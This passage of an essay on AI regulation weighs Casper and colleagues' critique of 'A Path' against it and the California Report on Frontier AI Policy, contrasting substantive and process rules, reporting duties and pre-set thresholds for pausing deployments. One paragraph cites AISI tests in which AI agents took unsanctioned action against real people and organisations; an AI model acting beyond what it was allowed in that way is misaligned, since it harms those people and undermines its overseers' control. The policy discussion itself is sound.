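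Casper and colleagues point out that opponents of rules on tobacco and fossil fuels also called for more evidence, and delayed action for years. They also object that five of the seventeen people who wrote *A Path* had ties to AI companies that the paper did not disclose. *A Path* later added a note that several had unlisted affiliations, but gave no details. Readers should know about such ties, but they do not make the argument wrong. The history is also selective, because tobacco companies were denying evidence that already existed, whereas the evidence for AI catastrophe was much thinner in 2024. And people who doubt a claimed harm are sometimes right, as they were about Bendectin, the morning-sickness drug that juries blamed for birth defects.

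Casper and colleagues' best point is that when developers hold the evidence, outsiders cannot meet a high standard of evidence, however great the risk is. They therefore separate substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which limit how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. They think regulation should first aim for process rules that help people identify and study risks, and that a lack of evidence is a reason to adopt such rules sooner.

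In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written at Newsom's request, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) take a position between the two. Like *A Path*, which has the same first author, the report calls for policy based on evidence. But it counts simulations, tests in which people try to make a model misbehave, and the history of other industries as evidence, as well as harm that has already happened. It also recommends policies that generate evidence, such as transparency requirements, whistleblower protections, outside evaluations and reports of harmful incidents. It does not endorse or oppose any particular bill. Later that year, Newsom signed SB 53, which includes several of these measures.

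The two sides agree about reporting more than their rhetoric suggests. *A Path* calls for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, and asks policymakers to investigate transparency requirements. Casper and colleagues complain that it gives regulators no particular role in these measures, and they want reporting to be compulsory. Some trade groups oppose compulsory reporting, but they object mostly to vague duties and cost.

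People disagree about what to do before the reports arrive, depending on whether they worry more about acting too early or too late. Those who expect AI to cause small harms before large ones can wait for the small harms to serve as a warning, but waiting is too risky for those who think the first clear evidence might be a catastrophe. Some evidence that was missing in 2024 now exists, such as the AISI tests in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. This evidence makes the risk less hypothetical, but it does not show how likely mass casualties are.

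Process rules could also repeat NEPA's mistake. A developer might report a dangerous result on time, and officials might then spend two years arguing about whether it justified a restriction. Bommasani and colleagues advise policymakers to base thresholds on clear goals and revise them as the technology changes. A legislature could apply this advice to restrictions as well as reports by stating now which test results or incidents would oblige a developer to pause a deployment or add safeguards. This would give supporters of waiting the standard of evidence they ask for, and give Casper and colleagues some assurance that nobody could raise it once the evidence came in.
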